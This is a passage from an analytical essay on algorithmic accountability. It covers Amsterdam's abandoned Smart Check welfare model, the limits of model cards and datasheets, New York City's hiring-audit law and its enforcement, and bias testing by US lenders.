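In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify this risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council endorsed his decision in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

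### Why did the disparities reverse?

Chance may explain some of the reversal. If 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, women would be about 22 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. Chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. If the model had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the ratio would be about the same, but chance would produce such a gap only about once in 200 times. Lighthouse Reports gives the ratio without a margin of error, so the total of 1,600 applicants isn't enough to dismiss the result as noise.

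A poor threshold is the likeliest reason for the extra investigations. Suppose the scores were calibrated on data in which half the cases were investigation-worthy. A score of 0.56 then meant odds of 56 to 44. If only 7 per cent of live applications were investigation-worthy, the same evidence would imply a probability of about 9 per cent:

(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096, and 0.096 / 1.096 ≈ 0.09

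An office that kept the cut-off at 0.56 would therefore flag many people whose applications were probably fine. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off. But a cut-off that is too low for everyone does not explain why the model began to wrongly flag different groups.

The reversals may have happened because the applicants changed. The city had tested the original model on people who applied in 2021 and early 2022, and weights that balanced one set of applicants could overcorrect on another. This would explain the reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants better than the one between men and women, because the city reweighted only by nationality. But reweighting by nationality can also affect other groups, as the figures for parents show.

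Another possibility is that the staff who checked the flags changed. If reviewers during the pilot cleared women more readily than earlier reviewers had, the count of wrongly flagged women would have risen even if the model had behaved the same way. The city could test this by having two employees independently judge the same files without knowing the applicant's sex. The threshold is a good explanation for the rise in investigations, but without such a test the reversal remains unexplained.

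### What welfare recipients wanted

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives, had asked the city to abandon Smart Check long before the pilot. City staff first presented the project to the Council in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began. After two more meetings, the Council advised in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. The city's first results on bias came two months later.

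According to Openresearch.amsterdam, council members had three concerns. They thought it was discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor for fraud. They considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and reduced the number of variables, then carried on. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a "crucial role". It did shape the list of variables, but the Council had advised the city to stop, and the city responded by improving the model. This closely resembles what Green and Viljoen call formalist incorporation. De Koning doubted that the Council would ever have approved, because its members feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member,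 said they had distrusted the project from the start and had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the need to document every change in a recipient's circumstances, and the distrust recipients felt from officials. In a 2024 letter prepared for the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Gemeente Amsterdam addressed some of these concerns. It promised lower fines and said it would not call people fraudsters for small mistakes, although national law treats every failure to report required information as fraud. These changes did not require a fairness criterion. The city had already abolished the Participation Council that January, after an evaluation found that the system was not working properly, and gave no sign that Smart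 Check was the reason (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

Later research suggests that officials may misjudge how recipients feel about such systems. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain for *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. In two of their three studies, participants used a scale from 0 (a public servant) to 100 (an AI program) to rate which they wanted to decide a welfare claim. The program was usually faster but wrongly rejected more people. On average, Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and British participants accepted 5 points more.

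In both countries, welfare claimants rated the AI program about 6 points lower than non-claimants did. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept it by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 in the British one, where participants could earn money for accurate guesses. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct. Telling participants that a claimant could appeal to a human official had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. In the third study, Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, and claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

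*Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's press release for the research, uses Smart Check as its introductory example and says it disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents. This merges separate results. The early tests showed bias against immigrants and men, while the pilot showed bias against Dutch nationals and women. The surveys also have limited bearing on Amsterdam, because Dong and colleagues surveyed nobody in the Netherlands and asked about wrongful rejections in exchange for speed, a trade-off Amsterdam did not propose. A gap of 6 points out of 100 is modest and does not show that most recipients would want such a project stopped. The surveys do give officials a reason to ask recipients directly before spending two years on a design.

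### Did the criterion strengthen the office?

The case gives considerable support to the claim that formal criteria depend on a bureaucratic description of the problem. Even the reporters' own tests had to use the staff's decisions about which flags were mistaken. But the city reweighted the data to discount part of what its records showed about nationality, and it used its own files as evidence against the office by counting the caseworkers' false positives. Complaints would probably not have revealed that pattern, because the 2024 letter reports only four since 2020 whose description included the word "discrimination".

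The evidence for the strengthening claim is mixed. When the reweighted model passed its test, de Koning said, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." Passing helped Smart Check go into live use despite objections from the Participation Council and de Zwart, which fits the claim. A few months later, measuring bias between groups helped end the project. Groot Wassink told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". If nobody had compared the groups, de Koning might have had a better chance of getting the further 12 months of testing he wanted.

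Amsterdam had other reasons to stop besides the bias results. The model had also failed to reduce investigations, and Dutch officials had recent scandals in mind. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud and resigned over the affair in 2021, and Rotterdam had suspended its own welfare model after reporters found it biased. A city facing less political risk might have responded to the same figures by adjusting the weights again.

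When Amsterdam ended Smart Check, the office kept its powers and went back to relying on caseworkers, whose own errors had been unequal when the city measured them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The 2024 letter also announces a pilot to test whether bias affects whom staff choose to investigate. The pilot would add random checks to the investigations that staff begin on suspicion, so this attempt to measure fairness would increase the number of investigations.

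## Does documentation make institutions accountable?

Amsterdam documented Smart Check at length. Its Participation Council could question city staff about the project but had no power to stop it.

In Real Life's *Odd Numbers*, the law professor Frank Pasquale quotes the legal scholar Edward Rubin's definition of accountability as one actor's ability to demand an explanation from another, and to reward or punish that second actor for its performance or its explanation. The Participation Council could demand answers and judge them, but it could not impose consequences.

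Pasquale thinks the main dispute is over who gets to ask the questions. Engineers usually want less biased algorithms, which tends to mean collecting more data, while the public may want to ask whether a company should build the tool at all. He also criticizes his own 2016 talk about Uber, in which he proposed fairer ways to rate and suspend drivers but played down the question of how much of each fare the company keeps.

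### What goes into a datasheet or a model card

In computer science, accountability often means producing a record. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which does the same for a dataset and is named after the sheets that come with electronic components. IBM researchers suggested a factsheet for AI services, in which the supplier declares how it built and tested them.

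*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists seven headings in a datasheet: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The dataset's creators answer set questions under each heading. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) quotes some of these questions, such as why they made the dataset and who paid for it. Other questions cover whether a reader could identify individuals from the data, or whether it contains confidential material such as medical records. A model card gives the developer, version, licence and a contact, followed by intended uses, test results and limitations.

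If somebody had filled in a datasheet for Amsterdam's 3,400 past investigations, they would have written in the composition section that the data covered only people the office had chosen to investigate. A careful author would also have warned, in the section on uses, against applying a cut-off chosen on these cases to ordinary applications. That warning could have spared some applicants an investigation, but only if someone with authority over the pilot had read and acted on it.

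### Three routes from a document to a remedy

Gansky and McDonald (2022) argue in *CounterFAccTual* that FAccT researchers take such readers and powers for granted. They call the faith in ever fuller documentation "metadata maximalism" and identify three ways the documents are supposed to do good.

Documentation is meant to create accountability first by helping developers notice ethical problems as they write it. But their employer's business model limits their freedom to change the product when something troubles them. The people the data describe also take no part in the process. They have not agreed to how developers represent them and have no way to settle a dispute about it.

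Buyers are supposed to supply the second kind of pressure by reading the documents and choosing better products. Gansky and McDonald reply that this information is lost as data is traded. A data broker who merges public records with location data keeps the sources secret, because customers could otherwise assemble the same product themselves. Brokers also buy from other brokers. An employer or landlord may receive a credit score as a three-digit number, with no record of the data behind it or the purpose it was designed for. A firm that infers sensitive facts to avoid the legal risk of collecting them has little reason to document how it inferred them.

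The documents are also meant to help people who have been harmed seek redress. A refused applicant would have to learn which system had affected her, obtain its documents and find a court or tribunal willing to hear the case. Gansky and McDonald cite a 2017 American study in which low-income people received inadequate or no legal help for 86 per cent of the civil legal problems they reported. Legal aid services had roughly one lawyer for every ten thousand lower-income Americans. Without adequate legal help, the applicant may learn from a model card how she was harmed but be unable to do anything about it, while the company cites the same card as proof that it complied with the rules.

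Their best comparison is with institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, which the factsheet proposal cites as a precedent. But researchers take a board seriously because it is independent of them and keeps its authority over studies in progress. The forms they submit would achieve little without that authority.

Gansky and McDonald want organisations that deploy a system to state its purpose, tell people when it affects their rights, and give them a route to an independent body. They also want representatives for people who cannot argue their own case. The staff, rules and files this requires would add bureaucracy in the descriptive sense. Members of the public could already appeal to a higher office in bureaucracy as Weber described it, and much of their proposal would extend that right to decisions made with software.

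They are less convincing when they argue that FAccT's work actively undermines such institutions. Their evidence shows that courts and legal aid are weak, but not that datasheets weakened them, and computer scientists who stopped writing datasheets would not take up legal aid work instead. The more likely danger is that companies will use published documents to deflect complaints. Their evidence for this is the history of online privacy notices, which let companies treat users as responsible for whatever they had agreed to.

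Their description of the research community is accurate. In Laufer and colleagues' review of FAccT papers up to 2021, about a quarter dealt with accountability, and most of those concerned self-governance, in which an organisation checks itself. Some community members shared the worry, and one told the reviewers that companies could adopt parts of the research in ways that lent harmful systems "a false sense of legitimacy". Only 60 of the 918 people the reviewers contacted answered the survey, though, so it is weak evidence of how many share this worry.

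### Who fills in the card

*Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) reports interviews with 75 technologists, conducted between 2021 and 2023, that bear on whether documentation changes developers. When asked which part of their work felt like a chore, they most often named the paperwork for releasing a system, which often included a model card. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, had once worked out the release steps for a product, and her colleagues had left the job to her ever since. When a team leaves its ethics questions to one person in this way, the others have little occasion to think about them.

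Another engineer objected that the card was subjective, because a colleague might answer the same questions differently. His team instead built tools that ran the model on the data and filled in numbers, and he had not decided whether the card needed a human author. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes a language model that writes the whole card from a model's paper and files. Without that paper, it left many more sections empty, so the method still depends on someone having thought and written about the model.

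Widder attributes this to technology companies' respect for work that looks objective. Colleagues can dismiss a person's complaint as partial more easily than a number, which seems impersonal. Ethics staff therefore gain standing by using measurements and standard forms. Widder fears that this weakens the standing of people who speak from experience, because each success reinforces the view that only measured problems count.

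Widder's main example is a woman of colour who worked on virtual reality software that showed every user a pair of white hands. She asked for other skin colours and explained how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. The company made the hands grey and told her that nobody had asked for the feature. The story shows how a firm can ignore experience, but it fits his argument only partly, because she had first cited research on how diversity brings users back, and that failed too. Her employer seems to have wanted evidence of demand from paying customers, which neither the research nor her experience provided.

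Widder recruited some participants through others, so the interviews can't show how common these attitudes are. But they suggest why a company might welcome a standard form and still treat filling it in as low-status work.

### How much do developers write?

Most evidence on completeness comes from Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing AI models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most downloaded models with publicly released weights. All but two had a model card, and three-quarters of the cards had fields about safety. But many developers wrote only a general disclaimer, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without describing any tests or observed failures. More popular models did not have fuller safety documentation.

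Completeness falls sharply outside the top 500. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automated tool over 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. It extracted the following:

| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A description that was more than a placeholder | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
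| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risks | 9.76% |

These figures partly reflect how the tool works. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the models, yet *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular cards and found explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. The tiny share of meaningful descriptions may have a similar cause. The low figures for limitations and safety are easier to believe, because studies using other methods also found these subjects neglected. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that more than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture, while about 60 per cent mentioned bias, often superficially.

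*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) offers the most direct evidence that accountability work turns into paperwork. In its collection of model cards up to 2022, 4,546 cards had a section on risks, and 8 per cent of those sections contained no information about risk. In the collection up to 2024, 64,116 cards had such a section, and 85 per cent of the sections contained nothing of substance. Nearly all of these still had the template's text asking the developer to describe the risks. The number of cards with distinct risk information also grew, from 322 to 2,672, but much more slowly than the number with empty risk sections.

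Mamirov and colleagues blame weak incentives. Documentation takes time, may reveal trade secrets and is largely voluntary, and outsiders have few ways to check it. Developers may respond when outsiders start checking. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic project, scores leading AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. According to the 2025 edition, the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and companies published new information in response. The scorers had no legal power, but they could embarrass a company in the press. One year's improvement doesn't show that such pressure lasts. Laws that require bias audits are an attempt to strengthen it.

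None of these studies covers welfare offices or courts, and Hugging Face hosts many models that no institution will use to make decisions about people. The studies measure what developers wrote but not whether it changed any reader's decisions.

### Records as evidence for a later challenge

A defender of documentation can accept nearly all of this and still reply that nobody can challenge a system without records. Gansky and McDonald agree that information about where data came from is essential for holding anyone responsible, and object only that it is "not enough". Widder calls the scientific documentation of disparities crucial. He cites the study that found face-analysis software less accurate for dark-skinned women and that a witness later used in testimony to the US Congress.

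The reply is sound, but it justifies some records much better than others. A card warning that the model "may make mistakes" would be useless to a lawyer for a welfare applicant whom Smart Check had flagged. A dated statement that, in the city's own tests, the model flagged 44 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate would help her far more, because the city would find it hard to deny a figure it had recorded before the dispute began.

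In the two best-known investigations, reporters had to test individual decisions and outcomes, and didn't rely on a document of this kind. ProPublica could do this because of a public records law, and Lighthouse Reports could do it only because city officials agreed to help. A model card could have helped them work out what to ask for, but a developer who chooses what goes on the card can leave out embarrassing figures.

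### A card for uncertain claims

*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new document, the Causal Card, to stop institutions from overstating what they know about why a disparity exists. For instance, an employer might argue that men earn more because they work longer hours. Such an explanation depends on a causal model, and the available data often fit several.

They use Adult Income, a census table that FAccT researchers often reuse, to demonstrate the problem. They applied three standard programs to it to infer what influences salary. One found a direct effect of sex and several indirect ones, through variables such as marital status and hours worked. Another found the direct effect of sex but no path from race to salary. The third, which leaves the direction of a link open when the data do not settle it, found a definite path only from marital status. An analyst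 who had run only the second program might have reported that race does not affect pay. The table has no data on inherited wealth or discrimination by employers, so no program could have found their effects directly.

A Causal Card has six parts. In the first four, the analyst records the decision and the exact claim, the causal models considered, the assumptions and omissions that matter, and whether the finding holds under other reasonable models. In the fifth, the analyst classifies the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. The sixth covers what the institution did in response. For the census example, Zanna and colleagues classify the result as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" and advise against asserting or denying discrimination based on any one program.

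Using a card to correct an overconfident formal claim adds another form to fill in, much as Green and Viljoen would expect. But the card is better than most examples of formalist incorporation because an institution can use it to record that it refuses to certify a system as fair. The card also states the assumptions, so opponents can see what to challenge.

We don't know whether anyone could use it that way. Zanna and colleagues have not tested how analysts, officials or affected people would use the cards. They accept that disclosure must come with a process for hearing challenges. A trial could give several review panels the same analysis, include a card for half of them, and compare their decisions.

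They also warn that institutions may stress uncertainty when it gives them a reason to delay a remedy. An office could write "unresolved" on its card every year and keep the system running. If it had to suspend the system until it answered a serious charge of discrimination, it would have a reason to look for better evidence. But someone outside the office would need the power to enforce the suspension.

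## Do legal duties to test for bias change decisions or produce paperwork?

Unlike a voluntary document, a law can oblige employers and banks to test their software for bias, and let officials punish those that don't. But such laws often leave organisations to decide much of what the test involves, and some sociologists argue that organisations use this freedom to reduce the legal duty to paperwork.

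### Symbolic compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known version of this argument from the early 1990s and brought it together in her book *Working Law* (2016). She began with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination but said little about how employers should comply. Personnel managers and company lawyers devised their own ways to comply, writing anti-discrimination policies, appointing equal opportunity officers and setting up internal complaint procedures, and other firms copied them. Judges gradually came to treat these measures as evidence that a firm had obeyed the law, often without asking whether the measures had helped anyone who complained. Edelman and her colleagues studied about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such measures more often over time.

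This pattern is known as symbolic compliance. A symbolic procedure is not necessarily a sham. A complaints office, for example, can advertise a firm's good intentions and also get people their jobs back. Edelman's argument requires evidence both that organisations adopt visible procedures that change little and that courts or regulators accept those procedures as compliance. If both are true, organisations end up setting the standard that officials use to judge them.

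Comparing New York City's law on hiring software with the US federal rules on fair lending gives a rough test of whether such duties change decisions. Both use nearly the same arithmetic, but the city relies mainly on employers publishing their results, while government examiners visit lenders and ask what they have done.

### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

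The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 30 per cent of black applicants and 40 per cent of white applicants, the ratio for black applicants is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Auditors calculate this ratio, which measures demographic parity, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Under the "80% rule", a rule of thumb that federal officials use, 0.75 would be a warning sign.

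New York's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer with a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, to keep using the tool if it posts the figure. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites complaints about employers that skipped the audit, the posting or the notices, but not about employers with bad results. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the law doesn't require the employer to agree. A rejected applicant can still sue under other discrimination laws, and a low ratio is most useful to her as evidence in such a suit.

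The city's rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants sorted by both sex and race. Only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of the 17, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, and these women make up 0.7 per cent. This is statistically reasonable, because a ratio based on 17 people means little, but it lets the auditor omit the only ratio in the example that signals possible bias.

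An audit can also miss a disparity when a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, because the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for all applicants, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. If all 50 of those men score above 80 and none of the women do, an employer that interviews only people who score above 80 would interview 50 men and no women, but the impact ratio would still be 1.00.

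Employers that share a tool may also share an audit, and in the city's example the vendor supplies records from several of them. A firm where the tool works badly for women could therefore post a good ratio based mostly on other firms' applicants. Even an accurate ratio does not measure whether the tool can identify good workers.

### Few employers posted anything

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the documents that 391 employers would have to publish if the law applied to them. The students found 18 audit reports, or about 5 per cent of the employers, and 13 notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which summarises an earlier version of the study, gives a similar share, with 14 audits among 267 employers.

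The title refers to a difficulty in interpreting these numbers. An employer that posted nothing may have broken the law, used no such software, or decided that its software was exempt. The city's rule makes it easy to decide that software is exempt, because it covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the software's score and a recruiter's rating equally can treat the tool as exempt, even though the score will still decide most cases if the recruiter rates nearly everyone the same.

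For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who had worked with the law. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of covered tools so far that most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Like the personnel managers in Edelman's history, companies and their advisers were deciding what a vague law meant.

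Most of the audits that employers did post showed ratios above 0.8. Other research suggested that many hiring tools fall below that threshold, so Wright and colleagues suspected that employers had withheld bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 could invite a lawsuit and be used as evidence in it, so a company's lawyers might consider it safer to break the audit law.

The fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of use could cost an employer $500 + 364 × $1,500 = $546,500. But if the employer had only a one in a hundred chance of being caught, the expected cost would be about $5,500, which may be much less than the cost of defending a discrimination case.

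The ratios may also be good because employers that received bad audits dropped the tool or demanded a better one before posting anything. That would mean the law had worked, but a researcher could not tell from employers' websites. They would need the unpublished audits and a record of what each employer did next.

### One problem or seventeen

The city gave enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly handles matters such as deceptive sales and workers' rights. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources to compensate, and had received few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

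In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

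In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells such audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their main figures match DLA Piper's. They also explain that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified the 32 companies as having published audits. The department's review therefore covered only employers that had posted something, and could not show how many others should have.

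The 17 cases remain "potential" violations because nobody has ruled on them. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to investigate all the potential violations, to study why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This defence is weak because the department was losing most of the test complaints and did little to look for violations itself.

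New York fits only part of Edelman's account. The department accepted nearly every audit it looked at, including many that the Comptroller's staff thought deficient, much as Edelman found judges deferring to employers. But she described firms that rushed to adopt visible procedures, whereas most of the employers in Wright and colleagues' sample posted no audit, perhaps because the law let them decide whether it applied and officials seldom checked. Those that should have posted one were disobeying the law rather than complying superficially.

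Enforcement may be getting stricter. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and his department has gained money, staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists automated decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. In October The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) described enforcing existing laws as part of his strategy. The City of New York's *Local Law No. 25* orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement should lead more employers to post audits, but it would not oblige them to act on a bad ratio.

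### How lenders test their models

American lenders have had to test for discrimination for much longer. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers credit generally. Regulators long read both laws as banning disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using, without a sufficient business reason, a practice that produces unequal results, whatever the lender intended.

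*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders meet these duties. Every interviewee at a lender subject to the laws described a team responsible for fair lending. Staff usually begin by rating how much risk a model poses, and models that approve or price loans rank near the top. They then review the model's inputs. Some lenders sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. Red variables are forbidden, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear connection with creditworthiness.

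Lenders also test the riskiest models for disparate impact, often using an adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of a protected group divided by that of a comparison group. If a lender approves 45 per cent of black applicants and 60 per cent of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75, the same as in the hiring example. But lenders generally do not record race except for mortgages, so many estimate it from each customer's surname and address. These estimates are imperfect, but regulators have accepted them, which gives lenders less reason to ask customers directly.

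One lawyer's institution used a different test, comparing the model's predicted default rates for each group with that group's past default rates. It considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the gap between groups. This test is close to calibration, so a model would pass if it reproduced a gap that earlier lenders helped create by charging black borrowers more.

### Looking for a fairer model

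Many lenders that find a disparate impact then search for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that predicts about as well with a smaller disparity. Most use drop-one analysis, in which staff remove one input, retrain the model and measure its performance and disparity again, then put the input back and try the next. The invented figures below illustrate this. The performance measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap, across all cut-offs, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who score below the cut-off.

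| Model | KS | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Without time at current address | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Without recent credit applications | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Without income | 0.40 | 0.77 |

Removing time at current address reduces accuracy very little here. If the lender still approved 60 per cent of white applicants, it would approve 42 more of every 1,000 black applicants than before.

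Drop-one analysis is easy to explain and document, but it examines very few alternatives. A model with 30 inputs has 30 drop-one versions but more than a billion possible combinations of inputs. The method also tends to fail when several inputs carry the same information, because the retrained model can rely more on the inputs that remain. One engineer said it "doesn't work anymore" for complex models. A few lenders instead build thousands of candidate models with different designs and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2 per cent of the best.

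Many lenders avoid such methods because they worry that using racial data to build a model would itself be disparate treatment. They often keep the data, and even the test results, from the people who build the models. One engineer described model builders who were told only that they had to change a model and had to guess how. Another institution gave its builders an automatic bias check but limited how often they could run it, so they couldn't infer the racial data from repeated results. Lenders base these rules on their reading of the law, which Black and colleagues think is mistaken.

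### What examiners can and cannot make a lender do

The interviews leave little doubt that the teams exist because of legal risk. Federal examiners, including those of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), can inspect a lender without a complaint, tell it to correct its procedures and refer unresolved problems for enforcement, whereas the federal agency for job discrimination mostly waits for complaints. One lawyer, who worried more about examinations than lawsuits, said their institution would not review its models at all without the legal risk. Another used news of other lenders' settlements to persuade colleagues to do better.

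Examiners also change the incentive that may keep New York employers from posting bad audits. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate can increase a firm's legal risk, because the results may become evidence against it. A lender that expects an examiner also has to worry about having no test to show them.

However, the fair lending team usually only advises, and business managers decide whether to adopt a fairer model. They may keep the original and accept the legal risk. They also decide how much accuracy the lender will give up. Some modelling teams rejected any loss, and one outside specialist described modellers who would turn down a KS of 0.49 because the original model had 0.50. A lender following that rule would reject the second model in the table and lose its 42 extra approvals. The same specialist said that lenders let a model's performance decline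 by 2.5 or 5 per cent as it ages before they retrain it. It is hard to see why a loss that small should matter only when accepting it would help a protected group.

Some staff lacked the power to insist, so they appealed to their colleagues' consciences. One lawyer described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing.

Some of the work is closer to what Edelman described. A lender that wants to launch a model with a disparate impact often prepares a justification for examiners. In it, the lender lists the model's inputs, performance and test results, and explains why it did or did not adopt any fairer version. According to one engineer, many lenders mainly want a "credible performance" of a search for a better model. Another lawyer's firm often skipped statistical tests of ordinary credit models because it was confident it could defend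 the models as common practice.

Examiners' expectations also limited what lenders tested. The law protects several characteristics, but one engineer said that firms mostly checked race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. A former regulator said that companies generally did no more than remove or change a variable. This is good evidence for the second part of Edelman's account, that a common procedure becomes the standard when officials accept it.

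Vague rules sometimes led lenders to do more, though. Regulators never prescribed a method or an acceptable loss of accuracy, and some engineers used that freedom to try better searches than any rule would have required.

Black and colleagues interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Some participants may have made their programmes sound better than they were, though their many complaints about their own employers make this less of a worry. More importantly, the study doesn't count how many models lenders changed, or how many people received loans as a result.

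### The credit rule changes

The federal government has since weakened the rules described in the interviews. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page says the Act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability". Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives July 21 as the effective date and says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. Black and colleagues say that courts have consistently read the Act as allowing such liability.

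Even before the rule, the CFPB had announced that it would not examine lenders for bias on statistical evidence alone. An agency can therefore end this kind of supervision without a vote in Congress. Because examinations are confidential, the public may struggle to tell what lenders have stopped doing. In New York, by contrast, anyone can read the audits that employers post, but the city seldom checked them during the law's first two years.

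### What the two regimes suggest

Fair lending is evidence against the sweeping claim that legal duties to test for bias multiply documents without changing decisions. Some lenders forbid particular inputs and choose among thousands of models partly for fairness, and the people doing this work say they do it because of examiners. But the examinations also lead to memos defending decisions managers have already made. In New York, the public evidence includes few documents and no clear case of an employer changing a decision because of one.

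A plausible explanation is that a duty to test has more effect when an official can return and ask what the organisation did about the result. Comparing two regimes cannot prove this, because they differ in many other ways. Fair lending programmes have had about 50 years to develop, compared with three for New York's law. Banks were already used to examiners and kept records of who repaid, while an employer may have no comparable record of how well its recruits did. The evidence also differs, because Black and colleagues heard from insiders who were promised confidentiality, while Wright and colleagues had to judge employers from their websites. A confidential study of New York employers might find tools that they had fixed without saying so publicly.

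The European Union's AI Act will eventually provide another case. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, include checking data for bias and keeping technical documentation. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

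The change to Regulation B could provide evidence sooner. It leaves the Fair Housing Act unchanged, so a bank's mortgages remain under a separate ban that doesn't cover its credit cards. A researcher could follow the same banks from before July 2026 and count how many alternative models they build and adopt for each product. If the banks stopped building alternatives for credit cards but continued for mortgages, the legal duty would be the most likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect because federal examiners may also ask fewer questions about mortgages. The banks would also have to share records they normally show only to those examiners.

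## When do fixed rules protect people better than discretion?

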